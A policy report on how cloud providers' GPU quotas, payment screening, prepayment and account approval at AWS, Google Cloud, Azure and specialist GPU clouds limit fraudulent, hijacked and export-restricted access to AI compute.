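# How Cloud Providers' GPU Quotas and Fraud Checks Govern Access to Compute

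## How GPU rental works and what counts as illicit compute

A cloud provider owns data centres and rents out the computers in them over the internet. Some of these computers contain GPUs (graphics processing units), the processors developers use to train and run most AI models. The term can also cover comparable AI accelerators, such as Amazon's Trainium chips. GPUs are expensive and often scarce, and a customer who vanishes without paying can cost the provider a lot of money in a few days. Providers therefore cap what new accounts may run, review requests for more, screen payments for fraud and close accounts that abuse the service. They do this mainly to protect revenue and capacity, but it means that private companies decide who may use a resource that governments have also begun to control for national security reasons.

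### Why AI developers rent, and how

Training a model takes an enormous number of simple multiplications and additions, most of which can run at the same time. GPUs do these calculations far faster than ordinary processors. The largest models need tens of thousands of GPUs in one place, with enough power, cooling and network links to support them. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, a study of cloud companies as intermediaries for AI regulation, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) attribute the preference for renting to the upfront cost of such facilities and to economies of scale. In this kind of rental, called infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the provider supplies the computing, storage and networking, and the customer supplies the software.

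Even OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the richest developers, own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by the research group Epoch AI. It estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI had access to computing power equal to about 1.7 million Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU, and Anthropic about 1.2 million. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in late 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. The very large general cloud companies, chiefly Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, are called hyperscalers. Companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, such as CoreWeave, Lambda and Nebius, are called neoclouds.

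Customers rent in four main ways.

| Way of renting | What the customer gets | What the customer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| On demand | Machines at once, if any are free, for as long as wanted | Full price, and no assurance of supply |
| Spot | Spare machines at a deep discount | The provider can take them back at short notice |
| Reservation | Machines set aside for a fixed period or until cancelled | Payment whether or not the machines are in use |
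| Negotiated contract | Large capacity, often for years | A long commitment, agreed with the provider's staff |

AWS sells spot capacity at up to 90% off and gives two minutes' warning before taking it back, according to its customer guide *Manage accelerated compute for AI/ML workloads on Amazon EKS*. Google Cloud offers up to 91% off and may reclaim the machines at any time. Spot capacity suits work that can stop and resume, such as a training run that regularly saves its progress. AWS also sells "capacity blocks", fixed windows of 24 hours to six months that customers can book up to eight weeks ahead.

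Large buyers mostly deal with people. Google Cloud sends customers who want reservations longer than 90 days to an account team, then raises their limits itself before it delivers the machines, according to its *Capacity overview*. Some contracts run much longer. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* lists contracts that average five years and total $66.8 billion in services not yet delivered. OpenAI reportedly gets most of its compute through long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*.

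### Four points at which a provider can say no

Suppose a four-person start-up wants to train a model to read X-rays. It opens an account on a hyperscaler's website and enters a payment card. Cloud companies commonly bill after use, so a new account amounts to a small line of credit, and when the provider accepts the card it judges, as a lender would, whether the start-up will pay. If the card or the name looks wrong, the provider can refuse at this point, when it knows almost nothing else about the customer.

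If the start-up's card is accepted, its attempt to launch a GPU machine can still fail because its GPU quota is too low, even when machines are free. A GPU quota is the provider's limit on how much GPU capacity an account may run at once. It does not guarantee hardware, so a customer with enough quota may still find no machines available. AWS counts its quotas in vCPUs, or virtual processor cores. Ten of its large p6-b300 GPU machines use 1,920 vCPUs, at 192 each, but AWS warns that the default quota for new accounts is often zero. The start-up has to ask for an increase, which the provider can grant in full, grant in part or refuse.

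Once the machines are running, the provider can monitor them only from outside. *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute* (Heim, Anderljung and Belfield, 2024) lists what a data-centre operator can ordinarily see: how many chips a customer uses, of which types, at what times, and how much internet traffic passes through them. The provider can infer some things from this, because a cluster that serves a finished model to the public has constant internet traffic, while a training cluster typically reads data stored nearby. But the provider cannot see what the model is for without direct access to the customer's code and data, so the start-up's X-ray model could look the same as a model with a much worse purpose.

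As a last resort, a provider can suspend a customer's whole account. Heim and colleagues rate this as highly feasible and already widely used, since the provider controls the hardware both physically and through software. The provider can also take gentler steps, such as stopping one job or reducing the number of machines a customer may use. In 2024, providers could not cut off just one model without looking at the customer's code or data.

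A provider learns more about a customer at each of these points, but by the time it has learned the most, the customer has already used some compute. An impostor refused at sign-up has only wasted an attempt, but one suspended after two days has already had two days of GPU time.

### Why renting is harder to govern than shipping chips

Compute governance means using control over computing power to observe or restrict what people do with AI. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield give four reasons why compute suits this better than data or algorithms. Large AI projects are detectable because they need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a government can keep from someone. They are also quantifiable, and their supply chain is concentrated in very few companies.

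Renting makes it harder for a government to detect who is using chips and to keep restricted parties from using them. An exported chip passes through an exporter, a shipper and customs, whereas a rented chip stays where it is and the customer may be anywhere. The data centre is still just as easy to detect, but outsiders can't tell whose work is running in it. Keeping chips out of a country also doesn't stop its companies from using them if a data centre in a third country will rent to them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) counts this among the gaps in US chip controls, which rest on the assumption that restricted parties will not get equivalent computing power through the cloud but do not themselves prevent it. A customer can also split work among several providers so that none of them sees all of it.

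Heim and Egan (2023), in *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)*, a submission to the US Commerce Department, argued nearly the opposite, that rented chips are easier to control than exported ones. Once a chip has left the country, they point out, the exporting government has no way to change or stop its use and little say over who gets it next. A cloud provider can cut off access to a rented chip at any time, and it already measures each customer's use for billing. A government could therefore aim controls at the heaviest users and adjust them as circumstances change.

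Both positions seem right, but about different parties. A provider can cut off a customer's access, while a government can do so only if it can oblige the provider to act. This power is also of little use against a customer the provider has misidentified, and Heim and Egan's own comparison depends on adequate checks of who the end user is. They wanted know-your-customer (KYC) rules for large users, modeled on those in banking, to establish who a customer is and who owns or controls it. *Closing the Remote Access Loop*, a contribution to the debate on cloud regulation in the policy magazine Issues in Science and Technology, says that US cloud companies still had no binding duty to verify their customers in spring 2026. Providers mostly decided for themselves what checks to make.

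### Three kinds of illicit compute

Illicit compute is computing power that is fraudulent, hijacked or restricted.

*Fraudulent compute* comes from an account that someone opened or expanded by deception, usually with no intention to pay. For example, a man might sign up under a false name with a stolen card number, run GPU machines for a weekend to mine cryptocurrency, and disappear before the bill is due.

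*Hijacked compute* runs on a legitimate customer's account or machines, but an intruder controls it. For example, an employee of a design firm might accidentally publish the firm's cloud password, and a stranger might use it to start GPU machines. The firm has a real name, a valid payment card and years of paid invoices, and it discovers the intrusion from its next bill.

*Restricted compute* is paid for, but it goes to a customer or serves a purpose that lawmakers meant to exclude. For example, Shenzhen University, which has links to the Chinese government, used Nvidia A100 and H100 chips remotely through AWS, although US rules barred Chinese buyers from purchasing them. According to *Issues in Science and Technology*, the case came to light only because Reuters journalists combed through Chinese procurement documents.

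Calling that last case "illicit" is a stretch, because the university's rental may well have broken no law, though it defeated the purpose of US export rules. As late as July 2026, those rules did not directly regulate cloud access, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). Since 19 November, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the rules, has required a licence for advanced chips in data centres that supply "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Morrison Foerster. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop remote access through third countries from undoing the limits on shipping chips.

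The three kinds of illicit compute differ in who loses money, which is probably the biggest factor in how hard a provider looks for each. Fraud costs the provider directly. Hijacking first costs the customer, who will then dispute the bill. With restricted compute, neither party loses money because the customer pays and the provider makes a sale. Commercial checks are therefore likely to be strongest against fraud and weakest against well-funded customers whom only a government wants to keep out.

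### What it would mean for a control to do more

Whether the providers' private checks already block more illicit compute than the law does, and for which kinds of offender, depends on how one measures it. Possible measures include the number of attempts refused, the number of GPU-hours denied (a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour), and an estimate of how much dangerous capability the refusals kept from people who would misuse it.

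These can conflict, as some hypothetical cases show. The cases assume that each GPU performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40% of an H100's rated peak, and that nobody pools machines from separate accounts.

| What the control stops | Attempts refused | GPU-hours denied | Operations available for one training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 fraudulent sign-ups, each good for 8 GPUs over two days | 1,000 | 384,000 | 5.5 × 10²⁰ |
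| One contract for 1,000 GPUs over a year | 1 | 8.8 million | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |
| One rental of 1,000 GPUs over three days | 1 | 72,000 | 1.0 × 10²³ |

The card check stops a thousand fraudulent sign-ups for the one year-long contract that is refused, but that contract would provide about 23 times as many GPU-hours as all of those sign-ups combined. The contract is also the only one of the three cases that would allow a training run above 10²⁵ operations, the level at which the EU's AI Act places additional requirements on a model.

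A model's capability does not depend only on the amount of compute used to train it, however. AlphaFold 2, which surpassed people at predicting the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about what the three-day rental provides. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield use it to show that compute governance may be the wrong tool for small, specialised models with dangerous abilities, since a limit low enough to catch them would also catch many harmless ones. If the three-day customer wanted to build such a model, refusing that customer could be the most important of the three refusals, even though it involved the fewest GPU-hours.

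Each measure has further problems. A count of attempts rises when one person tries five times, and it includes honest customers whom the provider turned away by mistake. GPU-hours are denied only if the customer does not get them from another provider. Capability depends on what else the customer has. Heim and Egan thought a handful of advanced chips would add little to what China could already do at home, but noted that Chinese developers might rent abroad for minor jobs to free their own chips for training. In that case, even small, routine rentals would add some capability.

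Providers publish little of the data that any of these measures would need. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) maps which types of GPU six hyperscalers offered in each of 187 cloud regions, but not how many. None of the ten experts interviewed for the study, three of them at hyperscalers, would or could give a figure or knew of a public source for one; the companies treat the quantities as highly confidential. Providers also do not routinely report how many sign-ups or quota requests they reject, or what the rejected customers would have run. Outsiders have to rely on cases that surface through a prosecution, a security firm's investigation or a reporter's reading of procurement papers. Those are mostly cases in which a control failed, at least for a time, so they are a poor guide to how often the same control works.

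## GPU quotas at Amazon, Google and Microsoft

AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft publish many of their quota rules. On all three, a new customer usually starts with little or no GPU capacity and has to ask for more. A record of use and payment improves the chances of getting it.

### What a new account starts with

AWS sets separate quotas for each account in each region (a group of data centres in one part of the world). It groups its machines into families and limits how many vCPUs an account can run at once in each. The P family contains its most powerful Nvidia machines, and the G family contains smaller ones for graphics and lighter AI work. The Trn and Inf families use Amazon's own AI chips. The European Sovereign Cloud edition of AWS's *Purchasing On-Demand Instances for Amazon EC2* lists a starting quota of 0 vCPUs for each of these four families and 5 for ordinary machines.

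AWS also sets a default quota of zero for machines with very large memories, machines for scientific supercomputing, and machines with FPGAs (chips that customers can reconfigure for a particular task). These are all expensive, and AWS presumably has far fewer of them than of ordinary machines. The zero default looks like a general rule for costly hardware rather than one specific to AI.

Google measures its GPU quotas in numbers of GPUs. To run a GPU, a customer needs a quota for that model in that region, plus a global quota that caps the total across all models and regions, according to Google Cloud. Someone with a regional quota for eight H100s and a global quota of one can run only one. Google publishes no standard starting quota for GPUs, but customers on its support forum report global quotas of 0 and 1. Free-trial accounts may have lower quotas than paying ones, and Google Cloud raises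 most quotas when a customer turns on billing.

Microsoft limits the total vCPUs a subscription can use in a region and also sets a limit for each family of machines. Pay-as-you-go customers start with 20 vCPUs per region and those with an Enterprise Agreement, a contract for large organisations, start with 350, according to Microsoft's *Quota operations guide*. But GPU quotas start at zero in Azure Machine Learning, the company's service for training and running models, according to *Manage and increase quotas and limits for resources with Azure Machine Learning*. Free-trial customers cannot get an increase until they upgrade to a paid subscription, under Microsoft's *Azure subscription and service limits, quotas, and constraints*.

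Microsoft also blocks some types of Azure subscription from using certain machine families, regardless of quota, either in a whole region or in part of one. Trial, student and developer subscriptions face more of these blocks than enterprise ones. A student could get a quota increase and still be unable to start the machine, so Microsoft advises customers to check for blocks before requesting an increase.

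Quotas tend to grow with use. AWS automatically raises on-demand quotas as a customer runs more, and since November 2025 it has offered a tool that does the same for many of its services (AWS, 2025). Google has a similar tool, but it works only for customers with enough usage history to predict from. A customer with a GPU quota of zero can't build that history, so they have to request their first GPU. New customers of Bedrock, AWS's service for renting access to AI models, have the same problem. In a support thread, *new aws account has 0 amazon bedrock quotas in all regions*, an adviser quotes AWS's policy of giving priority to customers who already use up their existing quota.

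### Converting vCPUs into GPUs

The number of GPUs a customer can run under a vCPU quota depends on which machine they launch. The p6-b200.48xlarge, one of the larger machines in AWS's *Accelerated computing Amazon EC2 instance types*, has eight Nvidia B200 GPUs and 192 vCPUs. The table shows how many of these machines a customer could run in one region under four P-family quotas.

| P-family quota (vCPUs) | Machines | B200 GPUs | List price for 48 hours | Time to perform 10²³ operations |
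|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None | Never |
| 8 | 0 | 0 | None | Never |
| 192 | 1 | 8 | $5,469 | 161 days |
| 1,920 | 10 | 80 | $54,688 | 16 days |

The prices are based on the on-demand rate of about $113.93 an hour in Vantage's *p6-b200.48xlarge*, an entry on a price-comparison site. The last column assumes, as before, that an H100 performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. It also assumes that a B200 is 2.25 times as fast, the top of the range in AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6e UltraServers and P6 instances*. The three-day rental of 1,000 GPUs in the previous section would provide the same total of 10²³ operations.

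A P-family quota of 8 vCPUs is too small to run any P machine on AWS's list, because even the smallest, with a single H100, needs 16. The same 8 vCPUs in the separate G-family quota would cover two small machines with an older T4 GPU each, or one machine with a much newer GPU that has 96 gigabytes of memory.

A quota of 192 vCPUs lets a customer run one machine with eight B200s, twelve machines with one H100 each, or two older machines with eight A100s each. Customers can switch between machine types in the same family without a new request if they stay within the limit, according to AWS's *How do I request a vCPU service quota increase*. The quota is a rough measure of AI computing power because it counts the ordinary processor cores attached to the GPUs, and the ratio of cores to GPUs varies by machine type.

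A quota also limits how much a customer can run at once, but not for how long. One eight-GPU machine running all year provides 70,080 GPU-hours, almost as many as the three-day rental of 1,000 GPUs. A customer with a quota of 192, enough for one machine, could reach 10²³ operations in a little over five months. The bill would be about $440,000, the same as for ten machines running for 16 days.

Quotas are far more effective against a customer who expects the account to last only a few days, because they limit how much GPU time that customer can take before the provider notices. At a quota of 192, the limit for one weekend is about $5,500 of GPU time in one region.

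### How the companies handle a request

The X-ray start-up from the previous section would go to AWS's quota page, choose a region, select the P-family quota and enter 192. It would have to file a separate request for each region where it wanted machines. AWS suggests that customers who want to test several machine types list them when describing their planned use, and say whether they will run them together or one at a time.

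*AWS EC2 & SageMaker GPU Instance Quota Increase Assistant* (Jamison, 2026), a page for start-ups hosted by AWS, describes requesting a quota increase as complex and error-prone, partly because on-demand, spot and capacity-block machines each have their own quotas. A customer who gets an increase in the wrong quota still cannot launch the machine.

AWS often approves small increases automatically, while larger ones may go to its support staff, according to AWS's *REL01-BP05 Automate quota management*. AWS can take a couple of days to put an increase into effect, and a partial increase may be of little use. If the start-up asked for 192 vCPUs and got 96, it could run six of the single-H100 machines but not the eight-B200 machine.

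On Google's form, customers specify the GPU model, the region and the new quota they want, and they usually need to request a higher global quota as well. An automated system decides most requests. Its criteria include hardware availability, how long the customer has used Google Cloud, and factors that the company does not name. Some requests go to human reviewers, who also follow criteria but can consider a customer's circumstances. Google Cloud may also ask for payment in advance, which it credits against future bills.

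Microsoft says Azure customers who request a new limit on a web page usually get an answer within a few minutes. If the request is denied, they can open a support ticket and make their case to an engineer. A ticket is the normal route for most Azure GPUs, according to *Requesting Quota Increase*, a guide for users of SkyPilot, a tool that runs AI jobs on several clouds. The guide tells users to expect a wait of a few days at most providers and to answer any emails about how they plan to use the machines. Microsoft's *Support escalation guide* asks for the region, the machine type, the desired limit and an explanation of what is blocking the customer. If a subscription also needs access to a blocked region, Microsoft's engineers review the request by hand and promise no deadline.

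The published criteria barely mention abuse. Google's quotas mostly apply separately to each project, a container for a customer's machines and data. Google also limits the number of projects, presumably in part so that customers cannot multiply their quotas by opening more. On the form for raising that limit, Google names past abuse penalties as a factor, and its Trust & Safety team signs the reply. AWS's own pages are vaguer about abuse, but an answer in the support thread *New AWS India account* lists "potential for abuse" among the factors AWS considers when deciding quota requests.

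The customer's stated purpose can also matter. A respondent in another AWS forum thread, *in general how receptive is amazon to service quotas increase requests*, warns that the company may refuse a large request if the use is unclear. But a reviewer can do little to check the description, since any customer could write "medical imaging".

None of these published criteria covers who owns the customer or whether export rules are meant to exclude it. A company with two years of paid invoices and a clear business plan would do well on all of them, whoever it ultimately worked for. The review therefore does little to keep compute from restricted customers. It also does little to stop intruders who hijack an account, since they inherit the victim's existing quota. It must mainly target new accounts, including those that fraudsters open.

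### Capacity, mistakes or fraud

The companies give three sorts of reason for having quotas, but not all of them give all three.

| Reason | AWS | Google Cloud | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing limited capacity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Preventing accidental use | Yes | Only as help in managing resources | Yes |
| Limiting fraud or abuse | In 2020; more recently for request rates | For the number of projects | Yes |

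Microsoft is the most direct about fraud. It tells Azure Machine Learning customers that quotas exist to prevent budget overruns due to fraud and to respect Azure's capacity limits, and it describes a quota as a credit limit. Microsoft's *Quotas overview* adds that quotas protect customers from mistakes and Azure from "deceptive or inappropriate consumption". Microsoft is clearest about Azure Lab Services, a small product for running computer classes that it will retire in June 2027. *Capacity limits in Azure Lab Services* calls the request for more capacity a checkpoint against fraud and says that the types of subscription fraudsters use most can start with zero cores of any kind.

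AWS now puts more weight on supply, telling customers that it maintains quotas to guarantee the availability of its resources. *REL01-BP01 Aware of service quotas and constraints* also describes quotas as guardrails against accidentally starting too many machines, and it mentions abuse only in connection with how often software may send requests to AWS services. AWS's earlier *Service Limits* (2020) also listed protection from malicious actions meant to increase a customer's bill, which seems to describe an intruder in a customer's account more than a customer who never intends to pay.

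How the companies run their quotas is better evidence than these short statements. A low starting quota makes sense as a way to prevent accidents, since a p6-b200.48xlarge that someone forgets to switch off on Friday evening costs several thousand dollars by Monday. But preventing accidents is a poor reason to refuse a request, because a customer who fills in a form to ask for one GPU is presumably doing so deliberately, and a provider worried about mistakes could let customers set their own spending limits.

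Scarcity explains refusals much better. Google's quota table has no standard on-demand quota for its H200, B200, GB200 and GB300 machines, only quotas for spot machines and for customers who commit in advance. When AWS introduced machines with Nvidia's B300 GPU in November 2025, it sold them through capacity blocks and Savings Plans, which give discounts for a spending commitment. It sent customers who wanted an on-demand reservation to their account managers, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 P6-B300 instances with NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra GPUs are now available* (2025). AWS also rations capacity blocks by price, which it regularly changes to follow supply and demand, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Capacity Blocks for ML pricing*. Microsoft says it blocks certain machines for certain subscriptions to distribute capacity between tiers of customer.

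But scarcity cannot be the whole explanation, because how long a customer has been with Google doesn't affect how many GPUs are free. Google could be favouring loyal customers when it shares out a limited supply, or treating an older account as a sign that the customer is honest, and it may well be doing both. Requiring prepayment makes sense mainly as protection against unpaid bills, since paying early doesn't add any GPUs.

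My interpretation would be wrong if the unpublished factors were mostly about fraud, which nobody outside the companies can rule out.

Counts of blocked attempts can overstate how much quotas limit illicit access to compute, because they include requests that a provider refused for lack of spare GPUs and would also have refused from an honest customer.

### Whether quotas would loosen if GPUs became plentiful

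AWS and Microsoft set quotas even on ordinary machines, which are much cheaper and easier to get than GPUs. AWS starts new accounts at 5 vCPUs, and Microsoft starts pay-as-you-go customers at 20 per region. In *New AWS India account*, from about May 2026, a customer reported a quota of just 1 vCPU. That was too low to launch a t3.micro, a tiny machine that needs 2 vCPUs and is included in AWS's free offer. A hardware shortage is unlikely to explain a limit that low.

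If GPUs were plentiful, quotas would probably loosen but not disappear. The restrictions that most clearly ration supply, such as Microsoft's blocks on cheaper subscriptions and the reservation-only sale of new GPU models, would have little purpose. New accounts might start with one or two GPUs instead of none. Providers would probably still review larger requests, because unpaid bills would still be a problem.

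Fraud costs a provider more when every GPU is in demand, because the fraudster takes machine time that the provider could have sold to someone else. When GPUs are idle, the provider loses little beyond electricity and wear, and it might decide that strict checks lose it more in honest business than they save. Any protection the public gets from strict quotas therefore depends partly on a GPU shortage that the companies are spending heavily to end.

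### Refusals that look mistaken

Complaints about refused GPUs are easy to find on the companies' own support forums, but they are not evidence of how often the companies refuse customers by mistake. Customers who get their quota rarely write about it, the companies seldom discuss individual accounts in public, and a fraudster could post a convincing complaint.

The undated post *Blocked by Automated GPU Quota Denials on Academic/Research Grant* describes a postdoctoral researcher with a Google Cloud educational grant and a single L4, a fairly modest GPU. Each request for a second L4 was instantly refused. Support staff said they could not override the decision and that the sales team would have to be involved, but the researcher contacted sales through its official form and had received no reply at the time of the post. The researcher suspected that the automated system treated projects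 funded by a grant as less trustworthy than those backed by a commercial credit card. This is a guess, though it fits a system that relies on payment history.

In two other undated posts, customers describe trying to get a first GPU. In *Unable to increase GPU quota*, a paying customer who wanted to adapt a Korean speech model found that Google's form would accept only a number "between 0 and 0". In *GPU Quota increase beyond 0*, an independent contractor called miend reported automatic refusals despite a long billing history. Google's sales staff said they could not help with a personal project and suggested technical support, but miend did not want to buy the support plan this required. A reply on the forum repeated Google's general policy without explaining the refusal.

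Azure customers report similar problems. In *Why are my all my GPU quota increases failing*, Tim (2025) describes requesting ten T4 and A100 GPUs in three US regions. The automated requests failed, and Microsoft closed the support tickets within minutes without a response. A Microsoft moderator then listed possible causes, mostly shortages, recommended asking one to three months ahead, and said an Enterprise Agreement could improve the chances of approval.

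In March 2026, Vo Van Nam had $9,000 in Azure sponsorship credits for a finance project but could not spend them on GPUs (*Quota increase for A100/A10 GPUs in West US 3/East US 2*, 2026). A volunteer moderator replied that sponsorship subscriptions, whatever their balance, are generally ineligible for GPU machines because demand is so high. If that is right, the refusal followed a policy and was not a misjudgement of this customer. The policy also makes commercial sense, since Microsoft would earn nothing new from the credits and could sell the same GPUs for cash.

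Vo Van Nam had asked for 24 to 48 cores, enough for one or two A100s. Nearly three weeks after the post, a Microsoft moderator answered as if the request were for 24 to 48 GPUs. Human review does not remove every error, especially when quotas are counted in cores, which are easy to confuse with the GPUs the customer wants.

The smallest of these refusals probably have more to do with people opening many accounts than with the unpaid bill from any one of them. The customer with the speech model expected to use 50 to 100 GPU-hours a month for $35 to $140, or roughly $0.70 to $1.40 an hour. At those prices, a fraudster with one GPU could use $34 to $67 of machine time in a weekend. The risk becomes serious only if the same person can open many accounts. Even at the lower price, a thousand accounts with one GPU each would cost the provider about $34,000 over the weekend. If the provider can't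 tell whether those accounts belong to the same person, refusing a new customer even one GPU may be reasonable, although it looks absurd in a single case.

### The case for and against secret criteria

Google says it keeps its automated criteria secret to be fair to all customers and to stop people from manipulating the process. The second reason is a good one, because if a company announced that it approves eight GPUs after 90 days and $500 of paid bills, a fraud ring would know how long to wait and how much to spend. Honest customers would also gain something from the announcement, but most would not plan their accounts around it.

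The argument from fairness is weaker. Applicants who don't know why they were refused can't correct a mistake or choose a sensible next step. They would need to wait or try a different region if there were a shortage, upgrade if they had the wrong type of subscription, or provide evidence of identity if they were wrongly suspected of fraud. The postdoc and the contractor had to guess which of these applied to them, and each went from one department to another without finding anybody who would reconsider the decision.

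A provider could give the general reason for a refusal and still keep its thresholds secret. Microsoft already does this in part. When it blocks a machine for a type of subscription, customers can look up a code, separate from their quota, that identifies the subscription as the obstacle. Telling an applicant that a region has run out of A100s would also be harmless. Explaining a refusal for suspected fraud is harder, because the details could help a real fraudster get through next time. Even then, the provider could offer a second review by a person who can change the result.

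For now, the main remedy for customers who are denied a quota increase is to use another provider. *AWS limit increase denied*, an undated post on a forum for people learning machine learning, is a customer's account of applying for G-family machines and being told that demand was too high. AWS referred the customer to its sales team, but the sales page logged customers out and the team answered only those who were logged in. The customer decided to stick to other platforms.

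## Access rules at specialist GPU clouds and marketplaces

Customers turned down by a hyperscaler can try a neocloud or a marketplace, where owners of GPU machines rent them out through another company's website. Some of these providers let new customers rent dozens of GPUs on the first day. Others require payment in advance, and CoreWeave must approve a customer's organisation before it opens an account.

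### Starting limits

In May 2026, a new Nebius account could run 32 H100s and 32 H200s in one European region and another 8 H200s in a second, according to Nebius' *Quotas in Compute*. An H200 is an H100 with more memory and about the same speed. At the speed assumed in earlier sections, the 64 GPUs in the first region would perform 10²³ operations in about 45 days. A new AWS account, by contrast, usually starts with no GPUs. Nebius' default quota for its newest GPUs, the B200 and B300, is zero unless the customer has reserved them.

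Nebius has two quota tiers, "default" and "full". It moves customers up automatically based on usage, at its discretion and without notifying them. To free up capacity for others, it may also cut a quota that a customer has barely used for a long time, usually with two days' warning and never below the default. That looks much more like rationing than fraud screening.

Runpod, a self-service GPU cloud, limits how much customers spend per hour rather than how many GPUs they use. A new account can spend up to $80 an hour across everything it runs, according to Runpod's *Billing overview*. At a hypothetical price of $2.50 an hour per H100, that would cover 32 of them. The limit rises automatically as an account builds up a history, or sooner if the customer explains the planned use to support staff. Runpod says the limit protects customers from unexpected charges.

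DigitalOcean, a cloud company popular with small developers, limits GPU machines according to a customer's "trust" tier. The first tier requires no prepayment, and customers can move immediately to one of the other four by prepaying $50, $250, $1,000 or $4,000, according to DigitalOcean's *How to View Resource Limits for Teams*. They can also wait for their limits to rise as they pay their invoices, or request an increase and give a reason.

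Some smaller providers handle requests for more quota much as hyperscalers do. Gcore's *Manage resource quotas* requires customers to explain their use case and limits them to ten unanswered requests at a time. Vultr's support team reviews every request by hand and looks for steady use and a good payment record. A newcomer has neither, so needing a history to get a first GPU is a problem at smaller providers too.

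### Who can open an account

Lambda has some of the strictest published rules for self-service customers. In July 2025, it accepted users only from a list of countries that included the US, Canada, Japan, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and every EU member except Romania. The list excluded China and India. Lambda also rejected debit cards, prepaid cards and payments made through a VPN, which hides a user's location.

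Lambda gives no reason for its choice of countries. I think payment fraud was a major factor, because the list omits Romania, an EU member that US chip controls were hardly aimed at. The list does exclude users in mainland China, but it is based on the user's location, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore with an ordinary credit card would seem to meet every published condition.

DigitalOcean says it uses payment details to verify customers' identities and keep out spammers and bots (*Payment Methods*). It rejects virtual and prepaid cards too, but it accepts Alipay, a payment service used mainly in China, so it does not seem to be trying to exclude Chinese customers in general.

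Runpod takes prepaid cards, although it asks for at least $100 per payment. It also takes cryptocurrency and suggests it to customers whose cards keep failing. Runpod's terms require users to declare that they are not in an embargoed country or on a US sanctions list, according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Runpod can close an account if it discovers that the declaration was false.

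Vast.ai, the marketplace in this comparison, asks a new user for a verified email address and a deposit of at least $5. Users can pay the deposit by card or in cryptocurrency, according to Vast.ai's *Billing*. Machine owners set their own prices.

Thunder Compute, a small GPU cloud, accepts only businesses in 29 countries and asks them for a tax number. I suspect this rule is for sales tax rather than KYC, because the countries include Switzerland and South Korea as well as Yemen and Iraq. Sales tax is often simpler to handle when the customer is a registered business. The company could still check the tax numbers it collects.

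CoreWeave has no open sign-up. It first approves the customer's organisation, and its sales team then sends an invitation. Its *Terms of Service* exclude anyone on US sanctions lists or located in Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria or Crimea. China is not among the excluded locations. The terms date from June 2022, a few months before the first broad US export controls on AI chips, and deal with sanctions, which are a separate body of law from export controls.

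The table compares six providers. A dash means the documents named in this section do not cover the point, but the provider may still have a rule.

| Provider | Starting GPU limit | Payment and tiers | Identity or company checks | Countries | Banned uses | Who reviews requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Undisclosed | By contract, or monthly after use | Approval of the organisation, on undisclosed criteria | Sanctioned places excluded | Includes unapproved mining and hiding one's identity | Sales for accounts; support takes quota requests |
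| Nebius | 64 H100s and H200s in one region | Pay as you go or committed volume; two quota tiers | — | — | — | Automatic for tiers; undisclosed for requests |
| Lambda | — | Credit card | Type of card, its country and VPN use | Only listed countries allowed | Includes mining | — |
| DigitalOcean | Depends on tier | Five tiers, with prepayment from $0 to $4,000 | Payment details | — | — | Undisclosed |
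| Runpod | $80 of spending an hour | Prepaid, from $10 | KYC for some cryptocurrency payments | Embargoed places excluded | — | Automatic, or support staff |
| Vast.ai | — | Prepaid, from $5 | Email address | — | — | — |

The bans on mining cryptocurrency make sense as a guard against unpaid bills. Mining on GPUs rented at full price usually earns less than the rent, so someone who does it may well not intend to pay. Thunder Compute immediately bans anyone it catches mining, cancels their credit and bills them for everything they used.

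### What prepayment changes

Someone who signs up under a false name and never intends to pay can run up a bill of about $5,500 in a weekend with one eight-GPU machine from a provider that bills afterwards, as in the AWS example. Runpod requires enough credit for an hour before a customer can start a machine. It then charges the account every five minutes and stops the machines when the balance reaches zero. Five minutes at the $80-an-hour limit costs less than $7, so the unpaid bill can't grow much beyond that.

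Prepayment removes most of the provider's credit risk, and with it much of the commercial reason to ask who the customer is. A hyperscaler checks an account's age and past invoices partly to predict whether the customer will pay, but a provider that already has the money doesn't need that prediction. If it asked for company documents anyway, it would have to pay someone to read them and would lose some impatient customers, for little benefit.

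At Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for customers on its own service, payment can replace a review. New self-service accounts now prepay by default, and adding $100 in credit moves a customer from the first spending tier to the second within minutes.

The argument is weaker for card payments, because they can be reversed. If the man buys his credit with a stolen card, its owner can dispute the charge weeks later, and the provider may lose the money after he has used the GPUs. Prepayment limits that loss to the amount he deposited, but the provider still has good reason to check that the card is his. This is probably why DigitalOcean rejects virtual and prepaid cards even though it encourages prepayment.

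Cryptocurrency payments generally can't be reversed, which removes even this reason to check customers. Some identity checks may remain, since Runpod tells customers to complete "any required KYC verification" before their first cryptocurrency payment. Runpod takes these payments through outside processors, which presumably run the checks. A processor looking for money laundering would have little reason to ask what the customer plans to train.

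Prepaid providers have other reasons to care who their customers are. A customer could use the provider's machines to send spam or attack other networks, and the complaints would go to the provider. Providers also have to comply with sanctions law. But neither concern gives a provider much reason to investigate a customer who trains models, draws no complaints and keeps topping up the account.

Prepayment therefore works well against fraudulent compute but poorly against restricted compute, because customers seeking restricted compute are willing to pay. It only partly protects against account hijacking. An intruder can spend the existing balance, and if the owner has turned on automatic top-ups, the account will keep charging the owner's card. Runpod allows at most one such charge an hour.

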